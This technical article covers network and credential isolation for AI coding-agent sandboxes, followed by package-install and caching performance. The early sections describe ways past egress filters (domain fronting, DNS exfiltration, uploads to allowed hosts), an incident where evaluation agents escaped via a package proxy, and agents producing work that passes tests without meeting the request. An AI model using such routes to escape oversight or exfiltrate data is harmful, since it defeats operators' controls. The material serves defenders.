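According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the name of the requested host and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Nearly all package managers use HTTPS, which encrypts the rest of the request, including the path, the account and the data. If the allowlist includes `github.com`, the proxy can't distinguish an agent downloading a library from a malicious package uploading the company's code to an attacker's repository. Docker gives the same warning about its own sandbox, and the risk applies to any domain where the public can store files.

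A program can also hide its real destination through domain fronting. It requests a connection to an allowed domain through the proxy but names a different domain inside the encrypted request. If one hosting company serves both domains, its servers may pass the request to the one named inside. Anthropic acknowledges that this can sometimes get past its filter.

Some filters do not check whole types of traffic. Before a program connects to a host by name, it normally looks up the host's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). CIRCL's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) describes a flaw in which Docker applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to these lookups. A sandboxed program could therefore send stolen data to an attacker's name server by putting the data into the names it looked up under the attacker's domain. Docker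 fixed the flaw in version 0.33.0.

The software that enforces the list can also have bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that early versions of Anthropic's runtime failed to enforce the network limit when the user had allowed no domains, which is the strictest setting. Trying to open a forbidden website from inside the sandbox would have revealed the problem.

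An operator who needs finer control can use a proxy that decrypts requests, checks them and encrypts them again. Programs in the sandbox then have to trust a certificate the operator supplies. The proxy can apply rules to parts of a request that a hostname check doesn't cover. Docker's release notes from November 2026, for example, mention rules that match a request's path and query. Codex can limit the agent to the request methods that programs normally use to fetch data or ask about it (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS) and block those used to send data, such as POST and PUT.

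The Codex restriction makes large uploads much harder, but a program can still put a small amount of data in the address of a GET request. The restriction also blocks some legitimate downloads. Git uses POST even when it only copies a repository over HTTPS, so an install fails if one of the project's dependencies comes straight from a Git repository.

### Two defaults for cloud agents

Codex and Claude Code both offer cloud versions that run the agent on the vendor's machines, but their default network settings differ. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes two phases in a Codex task. In the setup phase, a script installs dependencies in a container with full internet access. The agent then runs commands in that container during the agent phase, when the internet is off by default. Users can change the agent phase's setting to an allowlist or unrestricted access.

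Anthropic gives each Claude Code cloud session a new virtual machine and one network setting, which covers both the setup script and the agent's work. The default, Trusted, allows access to package registries, GitHub, cloud providers and many other development sites. The alternatives are no access, full access and a custom list. If a user chooses no access, even the setup script can't install packages from a registry.

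Even the no-access setting leaves some connections open. Claude Code still contacts Anthropic's servers to use the model, and GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy. Any connectors the user has enabled, which let the agent use outside services, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's own network. An operator who wants to close that route has to remove the connectors as well, and even then the setting doesn't isolate the sandbox completely.

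Administrators can't impose a stricter list on everyone. They can create an environment with a short allowlist and share it with the whole organisation, but members can still create and use their own. Anthropic's proxy records the hostnames that sessions request, which may help an investigator after an incident, but the record doesn't include what a program sent.

Defaults can differ between products from the same company. OpenAI's API sandboxes allow all outgoing connections unless the developer restricts them, while Codex blocks them by default during the agent phase. A developer who moves a task from Codex to the API and keeps the default settings would give the agent open internet access.

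### One task under both defaults

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to let customers of a web shop download their orders as a spreadsheet. The setup script has installed the project's 40 packages. Halfway through the task, the agent finds that none of them can write spreadsheet files, so it tries to install one that can.

In Codex, the install fails because the agent phase has no internet connection. The agent might then write its own code for the spreadsheet format, which the programmer has to maintain, or produce a plain text file instead that spreadsheet programs can open. Either may pass the tests without being what the programmer wanted. The agent might also stop and report which package it needs.

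The programmer can then add the package to the setup script, but that change makes Codex discard its saved copy of the container and run the whole setup again. A maintenance script may be quicker. Codex runs this optional script when it reuses a saved container, before it limits the agent's internet access. If the script runs `npm install`, it will install any package the programmer has added to `package.json` on the branch in use. In both cases the task waits for a person, so a job started in the evening may still be waiting in the morning.

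In Claude Code, the registry is on the default allowlist, so the install works and the agent can finish the task in one session. The installed files don't carry over to other sessions, but the agent's change to `package.json` stays in the project if the programmer accepts it.

This convenience increases exposure to attack. Suppose the agent picks a malicious package with a plausible name. When the tests load the package, its code can read the project's source code and the session's environment variables. It can also contact every domain on the Trusted list, which includes all addresses under `amazonaws.com`. Anyone can rent storage from Amazon at such an address, so an attacker could receive the stolen source code there. Anthropic says that its proxy also filters content and blocks malicious requests, but it doesn't say whether that would catch such an upload.

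Codex would have kept this package out. But its default is weaker if the malicious package is one of the original 40, because the setup script can contact any server. How much this matters depends on when the package's code first runs. With npm 12, which skips dependencies' install scripts by default, the code might not run until the tests load it, after Codex has cut off the internet. But if the setup script also builds the project, the build may run the malicious code while the connection is still open. In Claude Code's default setting, the same code could contact only the listed domains, but it could do so throughout the session.

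Neither vendor reports how often agents need a package that nobody listed in advance. Bloom Security estimates that agents run close to 350 installs a month on a developer's machine, so cutting off the registry could interrupt work often. But the estimate doesn't separate new packages from those a setup script could have installed, so the number of interruptions may be much lower.

As a compromise, both products let the user give the agent access to the registry and little else. In Codex, the user can turn on internet access for the agent phase, start from an empty allowlist and add only npm's domain. In Claude Code, the user can choose a custom list that includes `registry.npmjs.org` and leave out the default domains. The spreadsheet package then installs in either product, and malicious code can send the data it finds to far fewer places.

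A short allowlist is much safer than a long one. In a post from August 2026, which @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる* summarises in Japanese, Docker warns that blocking everything except a long allowlist is closer to allowing everything than it looks. Even a list with one registry leaves an opening, because registries accept uploads. An attacker's code could publish stolen files as a new package from an account the attacker controls. A hostname check wouldn't stop this, but Codex's restriction on request methods should. An allowed registry can also supply hostile packages, and network limits can't prevent that.

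### A package proxy is also exposed software

An organisation can replace the public registries on the sandbox's allowlist with a single address by running a package proxy, such as Artifactory, on its own network. When the sandbox requests a package, the proxy fetches it from the public registry and keeps a copy for later requests. This speeds up repeated installs and gives the organisation one place to record and block downloads.

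The package proxy, however, takes requests from code that the operator doesn't trust, and it has the internet connection that the sandbox lacks. If malicious code takes control of the proxy, it gains that connection and any access the proxy has to the organisation's other systems. OpenAI (2026) reports that its evaluation agents escaped their sandbox through a package proxy in July 2026, and that the stricter controls that followed slowed its research.

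A filtering proxy is in the same position but only reads a hostname, compares it with a list and passes on data. A package proxy has to parse the formats of several package managers, store files, manage accounts and follow links to other servers, and any of this code may contain a flaw that an attacker can reach from the sandbox.

Operators should maintain a package proxy as carefully as the isolation boundary and install its security updates promptly. They can limit the damage from a flaw they don't yet know about by placing a second filter between the proxy and the internet, so that the proxy can contact only the registries it copies from. The proxy also shouldn't be able to connect to the organisation's internal systems or hold credentials for them. Running a separate package proxy for agents is more work, but it keeps an attack on that proxy from reaching the one that staff and release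 systems use.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

If an operator puts a credential in a sandbox, malicious code running there can steal it without escaping. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes an example from Amazon's service for running agents. A helper function for installing packages checked package names poorly before using them in a shell command, so an attacker who could influence a name could run other commands in the sandbox. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used the flaw to read the sandbox's temporary Amazon credentials. They also found a way around Amazon's first fix.

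The attack never broke through the Firecracker boundary, but the boundary couldn't protect credentials that were already inside the sandbox. The attack worked only where the operator had attached an Amazon role, a set of permissions for using other Amazon services. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role to code that doesn't need one and giving other code as few permissions as possible.

Some credentials are needed only during setup, such as a token for downloading a company's own packages from a private registry. OpenAI's Codex lets users store these as secrets, which it makes available to setup scripts and removes before the agent phase. Ordinary environment variables remain available throughout the task, so a user who stores the token as one by mistake leaves it accessible to the agent.

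Removing the secret doesn't remove copies of it. A setup script may write the token to a settings file so that npm can log in, and the agent can read that file unless the script deletes it. OpenAI suggests adding variables to `~/.bashrc` if they need to last into the agent phase, but the agent could read a secret stored there too. During setup, the secret is also in the same container as third-party packages and an open internet connection. The safest token for this job can only read packages from the private registry.

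The agent needs other credentials while it runs. To push changes to GitHub, for example, it has to log in, which Claude Code's cloud sessions handle through a proxy. Git in the sandbox holds a limited credential made for that session. When the agent runs `git push`, Git sends this credential to the proxy, which checks it and confirms that the push goes to the session's working branch. The proxy then replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request. A malicious package can steal the limited credential, but GitHub wouldn't accept it.

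This proxy reads the requests, so it can block some that a hostname check would allow. For example, it can refuse a push to the project's main branch even though the destination is `github.com`. According to Anthropic, it also limits GitHub API requests to the repositories the user has attached to the session. Scripts that expect a real token may break, because the usual environment variable contains only a placeholder inside the sandbox. The user can supply a real token in the settings instead, but then any program in the session and anyone else who uses the environment can read it.

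Claude Code's cloud sessions have no equivalent protection for most other credentials. Anthropic says these sessions have no dedicated secrets store and advises users not to put credentials in environment variables. Codex's temporary setup secrets therefore suit a company with a private registry better. OpenAI's API sandboxes offer a third option, a vault that keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox.

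A proxy that adds credentials also has to check where it sends them. PCQuest reports that Docker Sandboxes had a flaw, fixed on 30 November 2026, that could let a compromised third-party agent kit send a developer's credentials to a destination the developer had not approved. Earlier that month, Docker had stopped its proxy from filling in custom secrets if the user had not named a destination for them.

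Even when the real credential stays outside, code in the sandbox can use the access it provides. Docker Sandboxes can forward requests to the host program that holds the programmer's SSH keys. @IT explains that malicious code can't copy a key through this connection but can use the key to log in to other machines while the sandbox runs. Docker's network rules restrict this by blocking SSH connections unless the user has allowed the exact address and port. Swapping tokens has the same limitation, so a compromised agent in a Claude Code cloud session could still push bad code to its own branch, where a reviewer would have to catch it.

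Narrow permissions still help when every other protection fails and a key leaks. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first 100 images, bots tried the typical Amazon key 51 seconds after publication, too soon for most owners to notice the mistake and cancel the key. Bots or their customers later used up the entire balance on unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys. In the other 200 images, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used a restricted key to run a model. The bots were looking for accounts to spend from, so a thief targeting a particular company might still find a use for a restricted key.

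## What a dependency install does and where the time goes

An agent can install packages once its sandbox can reach a registry. Installing the same project can take 20 milliseconds or a minute and a half, depending largely on which steps the package manager can skip. Some steps need the network and some run third-party code, so the operator has to know the steps to make decisions about speed and safety.

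### A JavaScript install

When an agent runs `npm install` in a web project, npm reads the project's `package.json` file. This file lists the packages the programmer chose, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. For example, `^4.17.0` allows any version from 4.17.0 up to, but not including, 5.0.0.

npm first resolves the versions, which means choosing one exact version of every package. For each package it downloads a manifest from the registry. Hallie (2025), in *Behind The Scenes of Bun Install*, describes a manifest as a file that lists every published version and its dependencies, and notes that a popular package's manifest can be several megabytes. npm picks a version that fits the range, reads which packages that version needs, and downloads their manifests in turn. It can't request a manifest before it knows that the project needs the package, so a long chain of dependencies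 takes many round trips to the registry.

A lockfile lets npm skip most of this work. It records each dependency's exact version and usually a hash, a short code computed from the package's contents that changes if they change.

npm then downloads each package as a compressed archive, usually smaller than 1 MB, and computes its hash. If the result matches the lockfile, npm has received the same archive that the lockfile's author did. The match doesn't show that the package is harmless, since the author may have locked a malicious version.

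Next, npm unpacks the archives and writes their files to the project's `node_modules` folder. Some package managers keep unpacked files in a cache and create hard links to them instead. A hard link is a second name for a file already on the disk, so the package manager doesn't have to write the contents again. In one of Hallie's tests on Linux, Bun took 325 ms to install a project by copying files and 109 ms with hard links. Hard links only work within one file system, so Bun has to use a slower method if its cache and the project are on different ones.

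Some packages also contain native code, which a compiler has to translate for the particular computer. An install script compiles this code or downloads a compiled copy. npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts, as well as the native builds that npm used to start automatically for packages without an install script (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). A package whose build is blocked may appear to install and then fail when the tests load it, and the agent has to work out why.

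Hallie, writing on Bun's website, attributes much of npm's install time to system calls. In a traced install, npm made almost a million calls in 37 seconds, while Bun made about 166,000 in 5.6 seconds, though tracing slows every call. But Hallie estimates that entering and leaving the kernel takes about 500 nanoseconds, so a million calls would add only half a second. Two-thirds of npm's calls coordinated its own threads rather than handling files. The number of calls matters more in a sandbox such as gVisor, which makes each one slower. An extra microsecond per call could add as much as a second to an install like npm's.

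### A Python install

Suppose the agent runs `pip install pandas` to get a library for working with tables. pip's documentation lists four stages: identifying the requested packages, resolving their dependencies, building wheels and installing them. A wheel is an archive of files ready to copy into place. If the package's author has published a wheel that works with the sandbox's system and Python version, pip downloads it and skips the build. Otherwise, pip downloads the source code and builds a wheel from it. The build runs code from the package, can take minutes and may need a compiler that the sandbox lacks.

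Even resolving Python dependencies can run third-party code. For years, many packages listed their dependencies only in a program called `setup.py`, so pip had to run it to read the list. *How uv got so fast* (2025) explains that Python's main registry began to offer dependency lists separately in May 2023. uv, a newer package manager, looks there first. If the list is missing, uv tries to read it from part of the wheel (a prebuilt package), then downloads the whole wheel, and builds from source only as a last resort. The fast route covers 99% of cases, according to *How uv got so fast*.

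In the remaining cases, resolving dependencies outside the sandbox to save time could run a stranger's code on the host. Both pip and uv can refuse source builds, which prevents this but makes the install fail if a package has no suitable wheel.

uv also downloads many packages at once and links their files from a shared cache. At the end of 2025, pip still downloaded packages one at a time and copied them into each project.

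uv is also faster partly because it postpones some work. Python translates source code into bytecode, which it can run directly, and saves the result for reuse. pip does this during the install, but by default uv leaves it until a program first loads the code. Comparing install times alone therefore makes uv look faster than it is for the whole task.

Python packages usually load quickly. In *The Import Tax*, Pittala (2026) measured the 500 most-downloaded packages on a Mac and found a median loading time of 12.3 ms and a 99th percentile of 400 ms. Large packages can take far longer in a new sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed pandas, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the natural-language library NLTK. Without saved bytecode, each took 2.74–7.28 seconds to load, and compiling accounted for 56–70% of that time. With saved bytecode, they took 1.00–2.80 seconds.

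Deleting a sandbox also deletes any bytecode saved inside it, so the next sandbox has to compile the same packages again. If the packages are in a read-only folder without bytecode, Python normally can't save any there, so it recompiles them every time a program starts. An operator who uses uv to prepare packages for many sandboxes should turn on uv's option to compile them during the install.

Pittala found that on Linux, compiling in advance removed almost all of the extra delay when a package is first loaded. On macOS it removed only a third of the total delay across all packages, because macOS also runs a security check on each native library it hasn't seen before. macOS repeats this check in every fresh environment, so it could slow a process sandbox on a Mac that gets a new set of packages for each task.

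### What each step needs

| Step | Needs the network? | Runs third-party code? | Can a cache skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve versions | Yes, unless a lockfile lists them | Only for some Python packages | Partly, but a lockfile skips more |
| Download packages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check hashes | No | No | Some tools don't repeat the check |
| Unpack archives | No | No | Yes, if it holds unpacked files |
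| Build from source | Sometimes, to get build tools | Yes | Yes, if it holds the finished build |
| Run install scripts | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the tool saves the results |
| Copy or link files into the project | No | No | No, but links are faster than copies |
| Load on first use | No | Yes | Saved bytecode skips only the compiling |

In many installs, every step that needs the network comes before any step that runs third-party code. So an operator can let the package manager download everything, then cut off the connection before a build, an install script or the tests run. Sandlock's adjustable rules would suit this, but the approach doesn't work for packages that download more files while they build.

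A package manager can also skip nearly all the steps if the project already has the packages it needs. Bun's *Global cache* describes how Bun first checks the `node_modules` folder and stops if every package is present in a suitable version. If a package is missing, Bun looks in its cache, and contacts the registry only if the package isn't there either.

### What lockfiles and caches save

pnpm's *Benchmarks* compares npm with pnpm, a rival package manager, in projects that start with different files already present. The larger project contains fourteen sets of development tools and comes to about a gigabyte. Every install used the same simulated connection, with a speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of 50 ms. These are the times from November 2026:

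| Already present | npm 12 | pnpm 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 s | 13.1 s |
| Lockfile | 27.3 s | 8.59 s |
| Cache | 23.6 s | 1.61 s |
| Lockfile and cache | 12.6 s | 1.17 s |
| All packages installed | 1.45 s | 0.02 s |

Adding a lockfile to an otherwise empty project cut npm's install time by almost 69 seconds. A lockfile is worth adding before considering a shared cache, because it is a text file in the project and gives the sandbox no access to other sandboxes. Adding a cache saved another 15 seconds. The remaining 12.6 seconds went mostly to local work such as unpacking archives and writing files.

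pnpm gained much less from a lockfile and more from a cache. Its cache holds unpacked files, which it can link into the project instead of unpacking the archives again. With a lockfile but no cache, pnpm took 8.59 seconds, less than npm took with both. Changing the package manager can therefore save more time than adding a cache, without giving sandboxes anything to share.

The savings don't show exactly how long each step takes. A lockfile and a cache both reduce the time spent getting manifests, so their savings overlap. According to pnpm's *Motivation*, pnpm's steps also overlap, because each package starts its next step as soon as it is ready.

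pnpm's developers publish these results, and each number is the fastest of three recent runs, so an ordinary install may take longer. They have less reason to favour one starting state over another for npm, and the smaller project in the benchmark shows a similar pattern. There, a lockfile cut npm's time from 43.1 to 10.2 seconds, and adding a cache brought it down to 4.45.

### How much of an agent's time goes on installs

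Even a slow install may take only a small part of the time an agent spends on a task. *AgentCgroup*, published in February 2026, covers 144 runs on SWE-rebench, a collection of software repair tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash on 111, including the same 33. Half of the runs took longer than 8.1 minutes.

Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, depending on the model, and running tools took 13–24%. Package installation took about 10% of the time spent on shell commands, while tests took 73.3% for Haiku and 44.5% for GLM.

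Shell commands made up 80.6% of tool time for Haiku and 98.8% for GLM. Installs therefore took between about 1% (0.13 × 0.806 × 0.10) and about 2.4% (0.24 × 0.988 × 0.10) of the whole task. In an eight-minute task, that is 5 to 12 seconds, so even a perfect package cache would have saved very little.

The share is so low because each task started from a prebuilt image that already contained the project's dependencies, and the agents added only what was missing. The measurements also exclude the time to download the images, which ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB. Podman, an alternative to Docker, spent most of the measured start-up time adjusting the ownership of the image's files for each new container. Other container software may not have this delay.

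Tools can also take up more of an agent's time than they did in *AgentCgroup*. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* that local tools took an average of 39% of the time on three coding benchmarks. If installs took a tenth of that tool time, they would account for about 4% of the task's total time.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the everyday work of 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Tools accounted for about 60% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer. The median tool call lasted 0.3 seconds, but the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. That share was 92% for Claude Code and 61% for Codex.

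Zhu and colleagues didn't measure installs separately. Some of the long calls may have been installs, but many were not. Tool time in Claude Code includes work that the agent hands to another agent and time spent waiting for the user to answer a question or approve a command. The public data leaves out the text of the commands, so other researchers can't pick out the installs either. Still, the pattern suggests that an operator should look for slow installs before trying to shorten every call, since one 96-second install takes as long as 320 calls of median length.

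### The overall gain from a faster install

If one part of a task takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by this factor:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

This formula is Amdahl's law. The gain can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes, because the rest of the task takes as long as before. The highest install share in *AgentCgroup* was 2.4%, which limits the gain to about 1.02. Start-up took 31–48% of the time, so removing it completely would make the tasks 1.4 to 1.9 times faster.

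Sivaraman and colleagues tested the opposite case, with sandboxes that started with Python but no packages. They ran 1,535 data science programs, each in a new sandbox that had to download and install what the program needed. Starting the sandboxes and installing and loading the packages took 7.31 of the total 9.85 hours, or 74%. When the sandboxes started from an image with the packages already installed, the whole job took 4.73 hours, which was about 2.1 times faster, even though the programs still had to load their packages.

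These times exclude any work by a model, so installs would take a smaller share of a real agent's task. The share also depends on how often the harness creates a new sandbox. The installs added about 12 seconds per program. If a task took eight minutes without installs, installing the same packages once would take about 2% of the total time. If the harness instead ran 30 commands in 30 empty sandboxes and each needed those packages, the installs would add six minutes and take 43% of the total.

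The share of time spent on installation also depends on the type of project. Adding npm's 96-second install to an eight-minute task would make installation 17% of the total time. With a lockfile, it would be about 5%, and a cache could then speed up the task by a factor of at most 1.06.

Sivaraman and colleagues also tested the formula, by recording agents' commands on three data analysis benchmarks and replaying them, first in each benchmark's own sandbox and then in a system with packages already loaded in memory. Preparing the sandboxes and loading packages originally took 28% of the time, and the new system did it 9.1 times faster. The formula predicts that this would make the whole job 1.33 times faster, and the measured figure was 1.3. On the benchmark with the shortest programs, where preparation took up nearly all the time, preparation became 16 times faster and the whole job 13 times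 faster.

Some tasks require agents to install dependencies in an empty sandbox. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents build software projects, the agent has to install missing packages itself. Grading starts in a clean container, so the agent must also write a script that reinstalls everything. *ICAE-Bench* counts a task as complete only if the public tests pass in that container. An agent that repeats the full check after each correction may have to wait for the same install several times.

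Preparing packages in advance is harder if the agent doesn't yet know which ones it will use. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. Some of those packages may already have been installed, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent had to stop for an install.

Installs can also slow down when many sandboxes share a disk. Choi and colleagues benchmarked short Python tasks that wrote about 200 MB per second, close to the disk's limit, even when only one request arrived every two seconds. When requests arrived twelve times as often, the average task took 6.4 times as long. The researchers don't say whether installs caused the writing, but installs do write many files. An operator who times one install on an otherwise idle server may therefore underestimate the delay when dozens of agents start work together.

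## Sharing a package cache with the sandbox

When dozens of sandboxes on one machine install the same packages, all but the first repeat work that the machine has already done. A package cache lets them skip the download and sometimes the unpacking. Docker users call three things a "cache": the finished layers of an image, a package folder that Docker attaches while it builds an image, and a package folder that the operator mounts into a running sandbox. The first two speed up image builds, but only the third can speed up installs that the agent starts itself.

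### The image layer cache

Docker builds an image by following a Dockerfile, a list of instructions such as copying files or running a command. According to Docker's *Optimize cache usage in builds*, Docker reuses a layer from an earlier build if neither the instruction that created it nor the files that instruction depends on have changed. Once one layer changes, Docker reruns every later instruction, even those that would produce the same result.

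The order of the instructions therefore matters. If a Dockerfile copies the whole project into the image before running `npm install`, changing one line of source code makes Docker install every package again. The usual remedy is to copy only `package.json` and the lockfile, run the install, and then copy the rest of the project. Edits to the source code then don't trigger a reinstall. But if the agent working on the web shop adds its spreadsheet package, `package.json` changes, and Docker reinstalls the other 40 packages along with the new one.

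pnpm's *Working with Docker* describes a slightly better arrangement. The command `pnpm fetch` needs only the lockfile and the project's pnpm settings, so the Dockerfile can run it before copying `package.json`. Editing a script in `package.json` then doesn't trigger another download. A later `pnpm install --offline` links the downloaded packages into the project.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the layer cache at a much larger scale. AI agents wrote Dockerfiles for 45,320 Python environments, and each agent revised its Dockerfile until the project's tests ran. The agents changed the dependency list far more often than the rest of the file, so the researchers told them to put the stable steps first and the dependency installs in later layers, where a correction would make Docker redo less work.

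The layer cache can also leave an image with outdated packages. Docker doesn't rerun an unchanged step to look for newer versions, so an image rebuilt a week later contains the same packages. To get a security fix for a system package, the operator may have to change an earlier layer, clear the cache or use the `--no-cache` option, as Docker's *Build cache invalidation* explains.

### The cache mount in a build

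A cache mount gives one build step a folder that persists between builds:

```dockerfile
RUN --mount=type=cache,target=/root/.npm npm install
```

Docker attaches the folder at `/root/.npm`, where npm keeps its cache when it runs as root. npm reads packages from the folder and adds any it has to download. If `package.json` changes, Docker still reruns the whole step, but npm downloads only the packages missing from the folder.

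The image includes the installed packages but not the cache folder. This keeps the image small, but if the agent installs another package in a sandbox started from that image, npm starts with an empty cache.

Docker's Dockerfile reference lists three modes for builds that use the same folder at once. In `shared` mode, the default, they can all write to it. In `private` mode, Docker creates a new folder if another build is already writing, so the second build may have to download everything again. In `locked` mode, the second build waits until the first has finished.

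The right mode depends on the package manager. Docker's example uses `locked` for apt, which installs system packages on Debian and Ubuntu, because apt needs exclusive access to its files. The example also removes a setting in the Ubuntu image that deletes downloaded package files after each install, so that they stay in the cache for reuse.

The `id` option names the cache folder and defaults to its path, so two unrelated projects that both mount `/root/.npm` share one cache unless the operator gives each a different `id`. The `uid` option sets the folder's owner, which is root by default. A build step that runs under another account can then read the folder but can't add to it.

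Docker warns that a build has to work whatever the cache folder contains, because another build may overwrite the files and Docker may delete them to free disk space. A build step without network access therefore can't safely rely on a cache mount, since it might work for weeks and then fail after Docker has cleared the folder. For such steps, Docker's reference has an example that copies a package archive into the image and then runs pip on it with `--network=none`.

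Cache mounts also do little for build servers that exist for only one job, since each server starts with an empty folder. The layer cache has the same problem by default, but Docker can save layers in a registry and load them on the next server.

### A package folder in a running sandbox

The cache has to be available while the sandbox runs for the agent to use it in its own installs. With a container, the operator can mount a folder from the host, for example with `-v /srv/packages:/cache:ro`, where `ro` makes it read-only. A process sandbox needs no mount because the package manager can already find the user's normal cache, but the sandbox's rules may stop it from writing there. A microVM has its own kernel, so the host has to share the folder with it or attach a disk containing the packages.

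If the folder is read-only, sandboxes can use the packages in it but can't add any. If it is writable, sandboxes can also save the packages they download, which speeds up later installs, but one sandbox can then change the code another runs.

The time saved depends on what the package manager stores and how it gets the files into the project:

| Package manager | What the cache holds | How files reach the project |
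|---|---|---|
| npm | Compressed archives | Unpacks them for each install |
| pip | Downloaded wheels and wheels it has built | Unpacks them for each install |
| uv | Unpacked packages | Clones them on Linux and macOS, hard-links them on Windows, or copies them |
| pnpm | Unpacked files | Hard-links them on Linux and Windows, clones them on macOS, or copies them |

npm and pip save the download, and pip also saves the build, as the developer site FAUN.dev explains. Both still have to write every file again. uv and pnpm can avoid most of this writing with hard links or clones.

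A clone, also called a reflink or copy-on-write copy, is a separate file, unlike a hard link, but it shares its data with the original until a program changes one of them. Cloning a large file therefore takes almost no extra space. Some file systems support clones, including Btrfs on Linux and Apple's APFS, but ext4, a common choice on Linux, does not.

The difference between hard links and clones matters when an agent edits an installed package, for example to print a variable while debugging. If pnpm has hard-linked the file, the agent is editing the copy in the store, and the change appears in every project that links the same package. With a clone, only the agent's project changes. pnpm's *Node-Modules & Hoisting Settings* therefore recommends that anyone who edits files in `node_modules` explicitly choose clones. By default, pnpm checks a modified file before linking it into another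 project, but this doesn't repair projects that already have the link.

Hard links can be faster than clones. On Btrfs, pnpm creates them in roughly half the time, because a clone needs its own record of where the data is on the disk. By contrast, since February 2026 uv has tried to clone first on Linux, then to hard-link, and copies only if both fail (*pypi uv 0.10.5*, 2026). This may take slightly longer on Btrfs, but an agent's edits to cloned files don't reach other projects. On ext4, both package managers end up with hard links.

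### Why a mounted cache may fall back to copying

A file system keeps a numbered record for each file, and a file's name is a folder entry that points to that number. A hard link is another entry with the same number. The number is valid only within its own file system, so creating a hard link on a different one fails with the error EXDEV.

Linux also doesn't allow hard links between two separate mounts of the same file system. If Docker mounts the package cache and the project into the container as two folders, hard links between them will fail even when both are on the same disk. According to pnpm's documentation, Docker also can't create hard links or clones between a container and the host's file system during a build.

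The install still succeeds, because uv and pnpm copy the files instead, and the operator may never notice. uv does print a warning. Astral's *Using uv in Docker*, a guide from the company that develops uv, mentions that setting `UV_LINK_MODE` silences it, but this doesn't make the install any faster. With pnpm, an operator can check the result by looking for files with more than one name:

```
find node_modules -type f -links +1 -print -quit
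```

If the command prints nothing, pnpm has copied or cloned the packages.

Operators can avoid the copying by putting the cache and the project in a single mounted folder. They can also use Podman with Btrfs. According to pnpm's *Working with Podman*, pnpm can then clone files between mounted volumes, though on ext4 it copies them.

pnpm can also use symbolic links, which store a path instead of a file number and so work across file systems. With the setting `virtualStoreType: global`, the project's `node_modules` folder contains links to packages in the shared store, and pnpm doesn't have to create every file again. The store must stay available at the same path for as long as the project uses it. Astral discourages the equivalent setting in uv because clearing the cache would break every environment that links to it.

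Copying is usually only slightly slower than hard-linking. In Hallie's test with Bun, it took about 0.2 seconds longer, far less than downloading a large project's packages again. Copying is sometimes faster, because hard-linking can be slow even when it works.

Hard-linking packages can be slower than copying them when the operator puts the package store inside a container image. The store's files are then in a read-only layer, and OverlayFS has to copy each one to the writable layer before it can create a hard link to it. pnpm's developers timed both methods with 2,074 packages for 13 related projects, using Podman on Btrfs. With hard links, writing the `node_modules` folders took 2.1 seconds, and OverlayFS copied 36,700 files. Copying took 1.5 seconds but wrote 874 MB instead of 366 MB. The time difference can be larger on ext4, where OverlayFS has to duplicate all the data. One project's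 automated build on ext4 went from 38 to 16 seconds after switching to copying.

According to pnpm, hard links can also be slow when the store and the project are both on a network drive or in a folder that the host shares with a virtual machine, because creating each link takes a round trip to the server or host. pnpm gives no timings for this case. Copying, which is set with `packageImportMethod: copy`, also has to create every file, so operators who use microVMs would need to time both methods to know which is faster.

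### A worked example

Suppose a JavaScript project has a `package.json` file and a lockfile, and an operator wants to install its packages in Docker with pnpm. This Dockerfile produces a cold install:

```dockerfile
# syntax=docker/dockerfile:1
FROM ghcr.io/pnpm/pnpm:12 AS tools
WORKDIR /project
RUN pnpm runtime set node 24 -g
COPY package.json pnpm-lock.yaml ./

FROM tools
RUN pnpm install --frozen-lockfile
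```

The `--frozen-lockfile` option makes pnpm install exactly what the lockfile lists and fail if the lockfile is out of date. If the project has a `pnpm-workspace.yaml` file, the Dockerfile has to copy it too, since it contains settings that affect the install.

To reuse packages between builds, the operator replaces the last line with a cache mount:

```dockerfile
RUN --mount=type=cache,id=pnpm,target=/pkg \
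    pnpm install --store-dir /pkg --frozen-lockfile
```

The first build still downloads every package because the folder is empty. When the lockfile changes later, Docker reruns the step, and pnpm downloads only the packages missing from the folder. The example uses a separate folder because this image keeps its copy of Node.js in pnpm's usual store, and a cache mounted there would hide Node.js during the install.

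For an agent's sandbox with no network connection, the operator first builds the `tools` part of the Dockerfile, which contains no installed packages, and fills a store on the host:

```
docker build --target tools -t agent-base .
docker run --rm -v /srv/pnpm-store:/store agent-base \
    pnpm install --store-dir /store --frozen-lockfile
```

Each new sandbox can then install from the store without being able to change it:

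```
docker run --rm --network none \
    -v /srv/pnpm-store:/store:ro agent-base \
    pnpm install --store-dir /store --offline \
    --frozen-store --frozen-lockfile
```

The `--offline` flag stops pnpm from contacting the registry, and `--frozen-store` stops it from trying to write to the store, which would fail on a read-only mount. The last command deletes the container once the install ends, so in a real system the harness would run the install at the start of a longer session.

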